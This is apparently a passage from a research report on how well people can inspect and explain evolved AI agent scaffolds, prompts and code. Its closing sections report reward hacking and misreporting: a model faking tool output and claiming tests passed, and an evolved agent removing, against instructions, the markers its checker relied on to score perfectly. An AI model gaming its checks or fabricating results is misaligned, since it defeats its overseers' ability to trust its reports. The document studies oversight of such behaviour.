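The restricted vocabulary consists of 91 functions for tasks such as finding shapes or filling holes. When the researchers sampled programs from Gemini 3.5 Flash, those in free Python solved more puzzles in all 15 comparisons, by 1.7 to 12.2 puzzles. The difference almost disappeared when an evolutionary search started from two model-written programs and recombined their parts without further model calls. The search solved an average of 58.4 puzzles with the restricted vocabulary and 60.3 with free Python, a gap no larger than the usual variation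 between runs. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues think that models write ordinary Python more fluently, while the fixed functions are easier for a search to rearrange. An evolutionary search could therefore use a restricted vocabulary and still solve nearly as many puzzles.

They also argue that a fixed vocabulary is easier to audit. This is plausible, since a reader has to learn each function only once, but they did not test how well people could read the programs. One case from their work on quantum error correction is encouraging, although it involved experts who had built the vocabulary themselves. When they rewrote a published decoder in a small vocabulary of 38 operations, they noticed a setting that a standard software package does not let users change. A fast version of the decoder failed on 47.66% of samples without this setting and 5.15% with it.

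A program can be easy to read and still follow the wrong rule. The researchers obtained a program that reproduced every example for 106 of the 120 puzzles, but at most 68 of those puzzles were solved correctly. So at least 38 of the programs, or 36%, followed a rule that fitted the examples but failed on the new case. Direct answering solved 28 puzzles that no program in the restricted vocabulary solved, and for 27 of them some search had found a program that fitted every example. An agent's code can also pass its benchmark by following a wrong rule. A reader might notice that a rule looks too narrow, but only if they already have some idea of the right one.

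### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, two systems from Google DeepMind, use a language model to evolve programs. FunSearch improves one function inside a fixed template, while AlphaEvolve can change a whole codebase. Their developers present readable code as an advantage of both. Researchers who read one FunSearch program noticed a symmetry in how it solved a mathematical problem. They limited the search to symmetric solutions and got a better result.

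Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *ResearchEVO*, object that such systems produce code without explaining why it works and leave people to work that out. Their own system evolves an algorithm purely for fitness, then has a language model search the literature and write a paper about the result. They say it discovered "human-interpretable" mechanisms, including a way of weighting errors by the layout of a quantum code. Because they are promoting a rival system, they have an interest in stressing that other systems lack explanations. An explanation written after the search could also be plausible but wrong about why the code works. The system's experiments, which include ablations, are better evidence of that than the paper's narrative.

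The two sides mostly make different claims. Readers usually learn more from a program that constructs a mathematical object than from a bare list of numbers, and the symmetry in FunSearch's program shows that experts can learn from such programs. But the program may not come with a correct explanation of why it works, and a large evolved codebase may be harder to understand than a single function.

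Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues also ran AlphaEvolve on their error-correction problem. Limited to the 38 operations, its best decoder failed on 4.26% of samples. In unrestricted Python, AlphaEvolve produced one that failed on 1.95% but took about three times as long to run. The researchers could recognise the unrestricted program as an exact equation solver, so experts can sometimes understand code written outside a restricted vocabulary. However, both decoders run entirely on their own code, whereas an agent's code relies on a language model for much of the work.

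## How well people judge prompts and code they did not write

The researchers who made sense of the FunSearch program and the evolved error-correction decoders knew those problems well, so their success is weak evidence about how other readers would do. No published study appears to have given people evolved prompts or agent scaffolds and measured how well they predicted the behaviour or found the faults. The evidence about human readers comes from other material, mainly software patches, short pieces of code and solutions to mathematics problems, so it applies only indirectly to evolved scaffolds.

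### Predicting how a prompt will perform

Nobody appears to have published a simple experiment testing whether people can pick the higher-scoring of two prompts better than chance. *Promptimizer* (2025) describes a related experiment, in which 16 social media users made content filters with automatic prompt optimisation and with a tool that left the user in charge. The researchers wanted to know whether the tool helped people write filters that were easier to interpret. But someone who helps write a filter already knows what it is for, while a person inspecting an evolved prompt may not.

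*Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (2023) suggests one way that predictions could go wrong. In its experiment, people saw items from a test of whether one sentence follows from another, but some of the instructions described a different task. The participants who followed instructions most strictly did the described task from the first item on. Participants who had shown that they could do the original task perfectly responded to the misleading instructions much as the whole group did, so inability to do the original task doesn't explain the result.

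The models that Webson and Pavlick tested often did the original task well even when the prompt was irrelevant to it. A reader who predicts a model's behaviour by imagining how they would follow the prompt themselves could therefore be wrong. Current models probably follow instructions more closely, so this mistake should be less common with recently evolved prompts. It can still happen, as with the GEPA prompts that kept a rule about output format even though many outputs broke it.

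Knowing the task well may not be enough to judge a prompt either. Wenliang and colleagues found that the best prompt for a coin-flip model can look wrong. They also studied a task in which a model has to learn which choices bring the most reward. Prompts that showed typical expert play earned less reward than the best possible prompt. They even earned less than a prompt that showed only the better option being chosen. The best prompt could earn the same reward as the expert demonstrations at only a quarter of their length. These were small models that did not use ordinary language, but someone choosing between two prompts could easily pick the worse one because it looks like good practice.

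### Reading patches that a program evolved

The closest direct test of how well people understand evolved text is *A Human Study of Patch Maintainability* (Fry, Landau and Weimer, 2012), which gave more than 150 participants tasks based on 40 patches for 32 real defects. The tasks tested whether people understood the order in which the code runs, the values it holds and what they would need to know to maintain it. The machine-made patches came from GenProg, according to *Impact of Tool Support in Patch Construction* (2018), and GenProg evolves its repairs by genetic programming.

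Fry and colleagues found that the machine-made patches were slightly less maintainable than human-written ones, but more maintainable when they came with automatically generated documentation that summarised each patch's effects and context. The notes in the Darwin Gödel Machine are less useful because a model writes them before the edit. An inspector would need a description based on the finished code to get the benefit Fry and colleagues found.

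This result should carry over fairly well to a single small diff in ordinary code. It is weaker evidence about a whole scaffold, where dozens of edits interact and much of the behaviour depends on a language model. The study measured maintainability, and someone who can maintain a patch may still overlook a harmful change in it.

Programmers can also run a patch instead of only reading it. *Show Me Why It's Correct* (2025) describes iFix, a tool that lets programmers compare what candidate patches do as they run. The researchers report that it saved a third of the debugging time in a test where 28 programmers validated automatically generated patches. An inspector could compare a parent agent with its offspring in the same way, but would have to repeat each run because a language model can respond differently to the same input.

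Experiments like these cover little code because the sessions are short. In *Characterizing Developer Use of Automatically Generated Patches* (2019), 12 developers worked with patches for 80 or 45 minutes. In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (2023), 16 people, nearly all of them graduate students, spent about an hour explaining in their own words what faulty programs were doing wrong. They had each program's error message and two pieces of feedback from GPT-4. Researchers could test readers of evolved scaffolds the same way, by planting a fault in a variant and counting how many readers describe it correctly. The readers' task would be harder, because a variant that runs and scores well produces no error message.

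### Small patterns that mislead programmers

Programmers can misread even a single line of code. *Does Confusing Code Confuse LLMs?* (van de Wetering, Solovyeva and Castor, 2026) summarises experiments by Gopstein and colleagues on "atoms of confusion", small patterns that cause people to misjudge what code does. Programmers worked out the results of short snippets by hand, and some patterns raised their error rates by as much as 60%. In C, for example, `printf("%d", 013)` prints 11, because the leading zero marks a number in base 8. Such patterns appeared about once every 23 lines across 14 large C and C++ projects.

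This is direct evidence about comprehension, because the participants had to predict results and the researchers could check their answers. Not all of it applies to evolved agents, because they are usually written in Python, which doesn't accept `013` as a number and lacks some of the other confusing operators. But Python does let programmers reuse a variable for a new purpose, which is on the list. The best SWE-bench agent from the Darwin Gödel Machine contains a similar case, the function that overwrites its `system_message` input before using it. Someone who read only the function's first line would expect that input to have an effect.

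A reader can describe code correctly in general terms and still be wrong about the details. Van de Wetering and colleagues found that language models explained nearly all the confusing snippets correctly but sometimes failed to predict their output. The prediction test used only five snippets per pattern, and people may differ from models. Still, researchers testing human readers should ask them for specific predictions as well as a summary.

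### Readability scores and human understanding

A program can measure thousands of variants, so automatic measures would be useful if they tracked human understanding. Scalabrino and colleagues investigated 121 measures of code, its documentation and the developers who read it. *Measuring how changes in code readability attributes affect code quality evaluation* (Simões and Venson, 2025) reports that individual measures correlated only weakly with how understandable people found the code, and that combinations did somewhat better, but not well enough for practical use. Counts such as cyclomatic complexity are therefore a poor substitute for testing whether people understand the code.

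Simões and Venson say that understanding also depends on what the reader knows. For a scaffold, this knowledge may include the programming language, the benchmark and how the model tends to behave.

Predicting readability ratings is easier than predicting understanding. In *Back to the Future*, Wang and Barr (2026) collected 1,100 pieces of code that people had rated for readability and fitted a linear model with 11 features. Four are ordinary measures, such as the length of the longest line. Two describe how closely the names and structures in the code are related in meaning. The other five measure surprisal, which is higher when a language model gives the text a lower probability. Perplexity averages surprisal over a whole text, but Wang and Barr measure it separately for parts of the code such as names, fixed values and assignments. A misleading variable name usually has higher surprisal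 than one that fits the code before it.

They tested the model on six sets of ratings, each time fitting it on five sets and predicting the sixth. The table gives the average rank correlation with the human ratings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation:

| Method | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Number of statements and declarations | −0.361 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, asked directly | 0.537 |
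| Wang and Barr's model | 0.638 |

If both sets of scores are roughly bell-shaped, a correlation of 0.638 means that the model and the human raters would put two random pieces of code in the same order about 73% of the time, compared with about 69% for GPT-6.1 Sol. The true gap may be a little smaller, because Wang and Barr chose the 11 features using all six sets of ratings.

One of their examples is a compact function that finds the day of the week using a table of numbers encoded in a string of letters. All five developers who rated it gave it the lowest possible score, but four older, established readability models ranked it above at least 74% of the samples.

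The new model may be most useful for comparing successive versions in a lineage. Wang and Barr made 13 kinds of edits that should reduce readability, and the model gave a lower score to 87.6% of the edited Python samples, rising to 96.8% when the edit inserted unreachable branches or unrelated code. This suggests the model could help people notice some of the inert code that builds up in evolved agents, although the inserted code may have been easier to detect than inert code that looks useful.

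The readability results have two limitations when applied to scaffolds. People rated how readable the code looked, but nobody tested whether they understood it. Removing comments lowered the model's readability score for 92.9% of the Python samples, but the model cannot detect whether a comment is true. The false comments in the Darwin Gödel Machine's agent might therefore raise its score.

### Solutions optimised only for correctness

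Selecting text only for its score can make it harder to judge. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI trained a GPT-4-family model on grade-school mathematics by reinforcement learning, rewarding it only for correct answers. The model solved more problems, but its solutions grew longer, worked through the same problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible.

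They then gave 75 contractors 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct, without a calculator or scratch paper. Every contractor saw a balanced mix of correct and incorrect solutions. The researchers excluded four contractors who did no better than chance and collected 15,983 judgements. People could reliably judge solutions from the model before this training, but they were slower and less accurate with solutions from the trained model. Their accuracy fell most on problems that the model could not reliably solve, where an independent check would have been most useful.

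The researchers' remedy, checkability training, used a second, much smaller model called the verifier. Each round had two steps:

1. The verifier learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using examples that the main model had written before this training and in earlier rounds.
2. The main model, called the prover, learned to write solutions that convinced the verifier. At random, its instructions told it to be "helpful" and write correct solutions, or "sneaky" and write incorrect ones.

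If *v* is the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for other attempts at the same problem in the same role, the prover's reward was

- *v* if *v* is positive and the solution suits the role
- −*v* if *v* is positive and the solution does not suit the role
- −1 if *v* is zero or negative

A helpful solution with *v* = 0.5 earns 0.5 if it is correct and −0.5 if it is wrong. Even a correct solution earns −1 if it convinces the verifier less than average.

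Over the rounds, the contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions. By the end, these solutions were about as easy to judge as the untrained model's, and far more of them were correct. But the prover solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this gap a "legibility tax".

The method worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. With a much smaller verifier, training became unstable and the solutions degenerated. Performance was strong when the verifier was as large as the prover, but legibility was poor.

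The sneaky solutions also became harder for people to catch, although the evidence is weaker. It comes from a pilot with 10 contractors, who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results.

The first finding is a reason for concern about evolutionary search, which also usually selects for the score alone. Kirchner and colleagues changed the weights of the model that wrote the solutions, so the effect should be weaker when a fixed language model writes the variants, because selection cannot change that model's writing habits. Scaffolds also differ from those solutions in having no single correct answer that a contractor could check in 45 seconds.

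A search could use the same remedy by having a small model read each variant and predict its behaviour on some tasks, then adding the accuracy of these predictions to the variant's fitness. This would reward variants for being understandable more directly than a perplexity penalty would. Nobody appears to have tested whether it would make scaffolds easier for people to understand, and the results on verifier size suggest that the choice of the model that reads the variants would matter.

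*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) describes an attempt to avoid the loss in performance. One model solves the problem, and another learns to translate its fixed solution into a form that is easier to check. The researchers judged qualitatively that legibility improved, and accuracy did not fall, but they left measurements with human readers to future work. If this approach were applied to an agent, the original scaffold would keep running while people read a translation, so they would also need evidence that the translation was faithful.

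### Reviewing more changes than people can read

People also have to find time to read the changes. Software teams usually submit code as pull requests, which are proposed changes that colleagues can review before accepting. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company set a goal of using AI to double accepted pull requests per engineer.

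The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its level in early 2025, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer doubled. Review changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer still wrote comments on about three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many without comment. He and colleagues found no sign that quality suddenly dropped. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The researchers acknowledge that these measures miss undiscovered defects and long-term maintenance problems. The measures would also miss a harmful change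 that caused no visible fault.

Even a skilled inspector catches few harmful changes if most go unread. If harmful changes are as likely to get a review as harmless ones,

overall recall = share of changes reviewed × recall on reviewed changes

The hypothetical inspector from the start of this report caught 75% of the harmful diffs they read. At the company's review rates, overall recall would fall from 67% to 51%. If an approval without a comment meant that nobody had read the change closely, recall would fall from 29% to 16%. The real figures could be higher or lower, depending on whether reviewers choose the riskiest changes to read.

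*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) studied open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. Humans continued to review about 80% of pull requests without detectable AI use, as in early 2024. For 42 accounts that used automation to submit large numbers of changes, the human review rate fell from about 50% to below 30%, though it fell less, to about 40%, in projects active throughout the study. These accounts are the study's closest match to evolutionary search, because both can produce many changes without a person writing each one.

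Automated review may not solve the problem. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey comparing developers' use of AI for review with how hard they found the volume of code to review. The results did not support the idea that AI review removes the difficulty. Interviews suggested that teams may adopt AI review because they already have too much to review, so the survey can't show how much it helps.

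Relying on AI may also weaken the skills that reviewers need. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which using AI while learning a new programming library impaired developers' understanding of the concepts and their ability to read and debug code, without making them significantly faster on average. Reviewers who let an AI system summarise every diff might likewise become worse at noticing when a summary is wrong, although Shen and Tamkin did not test experienced reviewers.

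Bodkin and colleagues propose testing understanding directly. In their "comprehension audits", independent auditors would choose a piece of work and question the people responsible for it for up to 90 minutes, without AI assistance. If nobody could explain an important part, any release that depended on the work would have to wait. A laboratory could audit an evolved scaffold this way because, under the proposal, whoever directed the work and accepted the result is responsible for it, however much of it AI did. For a long lineage, auditors could sample a few generations instead of reading every diff. Sampling could reveal that the team generally doesn't understand its agent, but it could easily miss a single harmful edit.

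## Explaining why a variant scores well

A person can know exactly what an edit does and still be wrong about why the score rose after it. *HarnessX* (2026), which describes a system for evolving scaffolds, gives an example. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 was answering questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web searches and several steps of reasoning. Its tool for reading web pages kept returning empty text from Wikipedia. In round 10, the system added a tool that requests an article's plain text directly, and an instruction to use it first. The share of questions solved rose from 74.8% to 79.6%, the largest gain in that run.

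Most of the gain probably came from the agent's new ability to read Wikipedia, because the system had predicted that the edit would help seven questions, and five of them then passed. But the same edit also undid changes from round 9, when the score had fallen from 77.7% to 74.8%, so up to 3 of the 5 points may have come from reversing a mistake. Records of the agent's work also showed that some of the newly solved questions passed because the answers matched patterns in the grading program, not because the agent had found the information. An inspector could understand the new tool from the diff alone, but would need the scores and these records to estimate how much each cause contributed.

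### Testing an explanation with predictions

Someone who knows why an edit helps should be able to predict where it will help. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) built this test into the search. Its system evolved a scaffold for a coding agent on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 command-line tasks. The original scaffold had a single tool, for running commands. Over ten rounds, the share of successful attempts rose from 69.7% to 77.0%. The same model, GPT-5.4, did the tasks, analysed the failures and wrote the edits.

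For each edit, the model had to record

- which tasks had failed and what went wrong
- the cause it inferred
- the change meant to remove that cause
- the tasks it expected the edit to fix, and those the edit might break

In the next round, the system reran all the tasks and compared the results with these lists. It could then undo edits that had not worked. This comparison can show that a list of tasks was wrong, whereas a written reason can make almost any edit sound sensible.

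Precision is again the share of predictions that were right, and recall the share of real changes that the model predicted. Over nine rounds, the averages were:

| | Precision | Recall | Precision of random guesses | Recall of random guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks the edits would fix | 33.7% | 51.4% | 6.5% | 10.6% |
| Tasks the edits would break | 11.8% | 11.1% | 5.6% | 5.4% |

The figures for random guessing imply that in a typical round the model predicted about nine fixes and six tasks improved, three of which it had predicted. Its predictions of damage were much worse. It made 43 in total and got five right, and it failed to predict another 40 tasks that broke. Random guessing would have got two or three right, so the five could be luck. Lin and colleagues conclude that the model can explain why an edit should help but cannot reliably predict what it will break.

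The comparison with random guessing overstates how well the model predicts fixes, because the random guesser picks from all 89 tasks and only a task that has been failing can be fixed. If about 27 tasks had room to improve, as the original score suggests, guessing at random among those would give a precision of about 21% and a recall of about 35%. The model did roughly one and a half times as well as that, compared with five times as well as guessing among all 89.

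Chance also limits how well anyone could do on this test. The agent had two attempts at each task in each round. If it succeeds at a task half the time, its number of successes will differ between two rounds in 62.5% of cases, even if nobody changes the scaffold. The agent's chance of success had probably not changed on some of the tasks that seemed to improve or break, and even a perfect explanation could not have predicted those results.

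The model that ran the search made the predictions, so the figures don't measure how well people understand such edits. The model had read reports on the failures and written each edit to target particular tasks, so it had far more information than a reader who sees only the diff. Researchers could give people the same test by showing them the scaffold, the diff and the list of tasks, and asking which tasks will improve and which will get worse.

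An edit can also succeed for reasons the model did not predict. One of the first edits added eight general rules to the system prompt, such as checking finished work the way the final test would. The model predicted that this rule and similar ones would fix 14 tasks. These did not include recovering a damaged database, which the agent had managed in one of two attempts. After the edit, it succeeded in both attempts and kept doing so for the rest of the run.

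Lin and colleagues explain this success by matching four of the rules to mistakes in the failed attempt. For example, the agent had invented missing values from a pattern in five visible rows, and one rule warned against generalising from visible samples. The match is plausible, but the researchers did not remove the four rules to see whether the failure came back. A second edit, which let the agent set time limits for its commands, took effect in the same round.

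### Interaction between parts

Even a correct explanation of each edit may not add up to an explanation of the whole scaffold, because the parts can affect each other. Interaction is the difference between what the parts do together and what they do separately:

interaction = combined effect − sum of separate effects

Suppose a memory note and a checking routine would each fix the same five failures in a set of 100 tasks. Each raises the score by 5 points on its own, but together they also raise it by only 5, so the interaction is 5 − 10 = −5. A new tool and an instruction that mentions it might instead have no effect separately but raise the score by 5 points together, which makes the interaction +5.

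How researchers run an ablation affects what they find. In the first example, adding either part to the original scaffold raises the score by 5 points, but removing either part from the finished scaffold doesn't change the score, because the remaining part still fixes the same failed tasks. Two sentences in the refund prompt hid each other's effects in the same way.

Lin and colleagues added parts to the original scaffold one at a time. The parts were:

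- long-term memory, with 12 lessons from earlier tasks
- tools, mainly a much larger version of the tool for running commands
- middleware, which is code that runs between the model's steps and can, for instance, force a last check before the agent finishes
- the system prompt, with 79 lines of general rules

The table shows the change in score from the original scaffold, in percentage points. It leaves out a separate column for the four easiest tasks.

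| | All 89 tasks | 55 medium tasks | 30 hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory only | +5.6 | +5.4 | +11.6 |
| Tools only | +3.3 | +9.1 | −5.0 |
| Middleware only | +2.2 | +3.6 | −1.7 |
| System prompt only | −2.3 | 0.0 | −5.0 |
| Sum of the four | +8.8 | +18.1 | −0.1 |
| Whole evolved scaffold | +7.3 | +10.0 | +1.6 |
| Interaction | −1.5 | −8.1 | +1.7 |

Across all tasks, the full gain is 7.3 points and the separate effects of the parts sum to 8.8, so the interaction is −1.5 points. Lin and colleagues instead compare the full gain with a sum of 11.1, which includes only the three parts that helped. Leaving out the system prompt makes the parts seem to overlap more than they do.

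The researchers also try to explain why the whole scaffold scored lower on hard tasks than memory alone (53.3% against 63.3%). They think memory, middleware and the system prompt all make the agent check its work, and the repeated checks use up time it needs for long tasks. The results in the table may have a simpler explanation. Tools, middleware and the system prompt each lowered the score on hard tasks when tested alone, and together these losses cancel out the gain from memory. The parts may still interfere with each other, but the scores on hard tasks can be explained without assuming that they do.

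The medium tasks give more reason to suspect that several parts fixed the same tasks. If the effects of the four parts had added up, the score there would have risen from 78.2% to 96.3%, but the whole scaffold reached only 88.2%.

### How much of this could be chance

These differences are small compared with the usual variation between runs. *AutoSaddler* (2026), which describes another system for improving scaffolds, reports results for scaffolds run three times each on 112 test scenarios. For three scaffolds made by two rival methods, the standard deviation ranged from 2.2 to 5.2 points. These figures are only a rough guide because the agents and tasks were different from those of Lin and colleagues.

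Noise affects an interaction more than it affects a single score, because the calculation combines several scores. With four parts, the formula becomes

interaction = whole + 3 × original − (memory + tools + middleware + system prompt)

where each term is a score. If every score has an independent standard deviation of 2 points, the interaction has one of 2 × √(1 + 9 + 4), or about 7.5 points. The measured −1.5 therefore gives no real evidence that the parts interact. Even the −8.1 points on medium tasks could be chance, since a score on 55 tasks is noisier than one on 89.

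The original score counts three times in the formula, so measuring it accurately would help most. The single-part scores may also be the noisiest. Each of those variants solved a whole number of tasks in every difficulty group, whereas the totals for the original and whole scaffolds include half-tasks. This suggests that the single-part variants had only one attempt per task. The system prompt appears harmful only because its variant solved 60 tasks instead of 62, so it could easily be harmless. Memory's gain of five tasks over the original is better supported but still uncertain.

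The full gain of 7.3 points may also be slightly too high. Lin and colleagues ran one search and reported its best-scoring round, and the highest of several noisy scores is likely to be partly luck. The score fell from 75.8% to 73.0% before peaking at 77.0% in the next round. The search produced an explanation for the fall and repaired two supposed weaknesses, but the fall was only 2.8 points, and some of it may have been noise.

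Repeating the whole search would test whether a gain depends on one lucky sequence of edits. *AutoSaddler* reports one such repeat, in which the second scaffold scored 58.6%, only 2.1 points below the first. The two scaffolds may still work for different reasons, so an explanation of one may not apply to the other.

### When five edits pass and the sixth fails

The clearest case of damage building up comes from *HarnessX*. The agent, again running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, played a customer-service assistant for a telecom company in τ³-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether an agent follows a company's rules throughout a conversation. In each round from 2 to 6, the search added a "reminder" rule. The share of tasks in which the agent complied with the rules changed as follows:

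| Stage | Compliance |
|---|---|
| Before the reminders | 89.5% |
| Round 4 | 100% |
| Round 6, after five reminders | 94.7% |
| Round 7, after the sixth | 80.7% |
| Round 9, after a redesign | 99.1% |

Every reminder had passed a check that rejects any edit that breaks a task the agent could previously solve. The sixth passed too, but compliance then fell by 14 points. *HarnessX* attributes the drop to conflicts between later and earlier reminders. The search recovered by replacing the whole stack of reminders with a different structure, which supports this explanation. However, nobody removed the reminders one at a time, so it is unclear which ones conflicted.

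The check missed the problem partly because it counted a task as solved if either of two attempts succeeded. If *p* is the chance of success in one attempt, the chance of passing the check is

1 − (1 − p)²

Suppose *p* starts at 95% and each of six edits lowers it by 10 points. The first edit lowers the chance of passing from 99.8% to 97.8%, a loss of 2 points. The sixth lowers it from 69.8% to 57.8%, a loss of 12. Both edits reduce a single attempt's chance of passing by the same amount, but the first edit's effect would be very hard to notice. A person who looked only at the fall after the sixth edit would blame that edit for damage all six caused.

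Of the 45 improvements predicted for the first five reminders, 41 (91%) had happened. This record made matters worse, because it led the model that reviewed edits to approve a sixth reminder, even though it had recorded as a risk that all five were of the same type. The predictions covered only tasks that the edits were supposed to help, so they could all be right while other tasks became less reliable.

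Compliance had already fallen from 100% to 94.7% between rounds 4 and 6. The system treats a change of up to 5% in one round as noise, which may be why it didn't flag this fall. Comparing each version with its best ancestor as well as its parent would have made the decline easier to see. By round 7, the agent was more than 19 points below its round-4 version.

Reading the diffs one at a time has a similar weakness, because each diff contains one sensible reminder and the conflict exists only between reminders from different diffs. Adding a sixth rule creates five new pairs to consider, for a total of 15. An inspector would be more likely to notice the problem by occasionally reading the complete prompt and asking what the agent should do when two of its rules apply at once.

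Another case besides telecom was GAIA with GPT-5.4, where a search that kept a single scaffold for all tasks reached 73.8% in round 4 but ended at 49.5%, a fall too large to blame on noise. When the search could keep separate scaffolds for different groups of tasks, it finished at 87.4%. With separate scaffolds, a change that hurts one group is less likely to hurt the others, but a person inspecting the result has several scaffolds to explain.

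### What a good explanation would predict

An explanation should lead to predictions that could turn out to be false, on results that played no part in forming it. Take the claim that the GAIA agent improved because it could read Wikipedia again. If this is right:

- On new questions, the new tool should help when the answer is in a Wikipedia article that the old tool could not open, and make little difference otherwise.
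- Removing the new tool while keeping the other round-10 changes should bring back many of the old failures.
- Another model with the same broken page reader should also benefit, provided it can use the tool properly.

The first test requires new tasks because an explanation can fit every result it was based on and still be wrong. The puzzle programs that reproduced every example but failed on the next grid had the same problem. *HarnessX* reports an average gain of 14.5 points across 15 combinations of models and benchmarks, but it has no such test because it measured every gain on the tasks that guided the search.

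The system checks whether a new tool or piece of code ran. For the Wikipedia tool, it looked for at least one call in the next round. This check can rule out a tool as the cause of a gain if the agent never called it. But the agent could also call a tool on a question that it would have solved anyway.

An evolved scaffold may also score better simply because it lets the model do more work, as when it makes several attempts and picks one. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) separates this effect by giving the original scaffold as much computing as the evolved one uses:

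total gain = (original with extra computing − original) + (evolved − original with extra computing)

Suppose, for example, that the original scaffold scores 60%, or 66% when given the same extra computing as the evolved scaffold, which scores 70%. Then 6 of the 10 points gained come from extra computing, and only the other 4 could come from the scaffold's design. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) likewise compares scaffold evolution with repeated and revised attempts under the same budget, to test whether a search has produced a reusable improvement or just found solutions to the tasks it was scored on.

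A higher score also doesn't necessarily mean that the agent can do anything new. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) reports three searches on each of three benchmarks. The optimized scaffolds succeeded more often on the first attempt, but their average advantage over the original shrank when both had 64 or 128 attempts. Much of the gain may therefore have come from making the model more reliable at tasks it could already solve occasionally.

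Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing the updated agent with a frozen earlier version, under matched conditions and on tasks that the search has not used, and reporting regressions and costs along with the gains. Lin and colleagues went part of the way by testing their finished scaffold in new settings without changing it:

| Setting | Original scaffold | Evolved scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| New tasks (SWE-bench Verified), GPT-5.4 | 75.2% | 75.6% |
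| Same tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 51.7% | 61.8% |
| Same tasks, Qwen-3.6-Plus | 56.2% | 62.5% |
| Same tasks, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 36.5% | 41.6% |

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, so the gain there is about two tasks and could easily be chance. The evolved scaffold used 12% fewer tokens, which is useful but doesn't explain its higher score on the original benchmark. The researchers argue that the scaffold contains general engineering experience, but this test only weakly supports that as an explanation of the score, because the scaffold barely raised success on new tasks.

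The results with other models are stronger evidence that the scaffold doesn't depend on behaviour specific to GPT-5.4. But they come from the same 89 tasks that guided the search, so the scaffold could still be specialised for those tasks. Lin and colleagues think weaker models gained more because stronger ones can work out the same methods without the scaffold. That doesn't explain why GPT-5.4 gained 7.3 points at the reasoning setting used in the search but only 2.3 at both a lower and a higher setting. The researchers attribute the smaller gains to time limits tuned to the original setting. Selecting the best round at that setting may also have inflated the gain there.

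They tested the scaffold only as a whole in these settings. If memory caused most of the improvement, adding memory alone should also help the other models and carry over to new tasks. An explanation may also depend on whether the model can use an edit. In *HarnessX*, 39% to 48% of the improvements predicted for the most effective kinds of edit on software faults appeared with the two stronger models. With the small model Qwen3.5-9B, the figure was about 5% for every kind of edit. According to the paper, the small model could not carry out the fixes, so correctly diagnosing a failure did not raise its score.

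## Recognising harmful changes in an evolved scaffold

An edit can also raise a score by interfering with how the search measures performance. The search treats such an edit like any other improvement and builds on it, so a person has to notice the problem. In the best-documented case, an agent from the Darwin Gödel Machine got a perfect score by switching off the check it was supposed to pass.

### The agent that removed the markers

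The model behind that agent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sometimes faked tool use when a conversation became very long. In one example, it wrote out a command to run software tests, followed by output in which all six tests passed, without running anything. The invented output became part of the conversation, and Sakana AI reports that the agent later treated its changes as having passed the tests.

Zhang and colleagues ran a separate search to eliminate this behaviour. Each new agent attempted three SWE-bench tasks and received between 0 and 2 points for each. It could earn up to 1 point for a log without invented tool use and, only if the log was clean, up to 1 more for using tools in every model call. To detect invented tool use, the researchers made the agent's code write special markers around the record of every real tool use. A model that imitated such a record would copy the markers too, so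 a marker in the model's own text showed that the record was imitated.

The search ran for 150 iterations. Agent 96 scored 1.67 legitimately, since its ancestors had improved the record of tool use and tried deleting invented output. Agent 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, because its code no longer wrote the markers. The model then had no markers to copy, so the check did not detect the tool use that the agent still invented. Zhang and colleagues had told the agent not to change the markers. They had also hidden the checking functions from it, after finding that agents cheated more often when these functions were visible.

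The edit changes about two dozen lines. It replaces the three markers with an entry called "tool_invocation", which holds the tool's name, input and result. One new comment accurately describes the change: "Use structured format instead of text markers". The new log contains the same information in a tidier form. Someone who had never heard of the check would probably think the edit was routine cleanup, but someone who knew what the markers were for could recognise the harm from that comment alone. Many evolved prompts describe the exploit they rely on, but here the code and its comments describe the change without mentioning its effect.

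Sakana AI credits the discovery to the system's record of every change and says the case was easy to detect. But the researchers had also designed the markers and forbidden the change, and a perfect score after two modifications gave them a reason to look. An outside inspector might lack these advantages, and would lack most of them without the lineage's records. The case also doesn't show how often people catch such edits, because nobody knows how many others went unnoticed.

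### Planting harmful edits in real diffs

Measuring how well harmful edits are detected requires edits already known to be harmful or harmless. In 2026, researchers auditing self-improving agents planted such edits in the agents' recorded changes. They were looking for harness tampering, their term for modifications that produce illusory gains, or that break rules on matters such as authorisation, the origin of results or the completeness of records, without making the agent more capable.

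This definition ignores intent, so an accident can count as tampering. For example, the best SWE-bench agent has a function that is described as keeping tool results unchanged but discards or summarises the older ones. An auditor could reasonably flag it for making the agent's record less faithful, although it looks like an ordinary bug.

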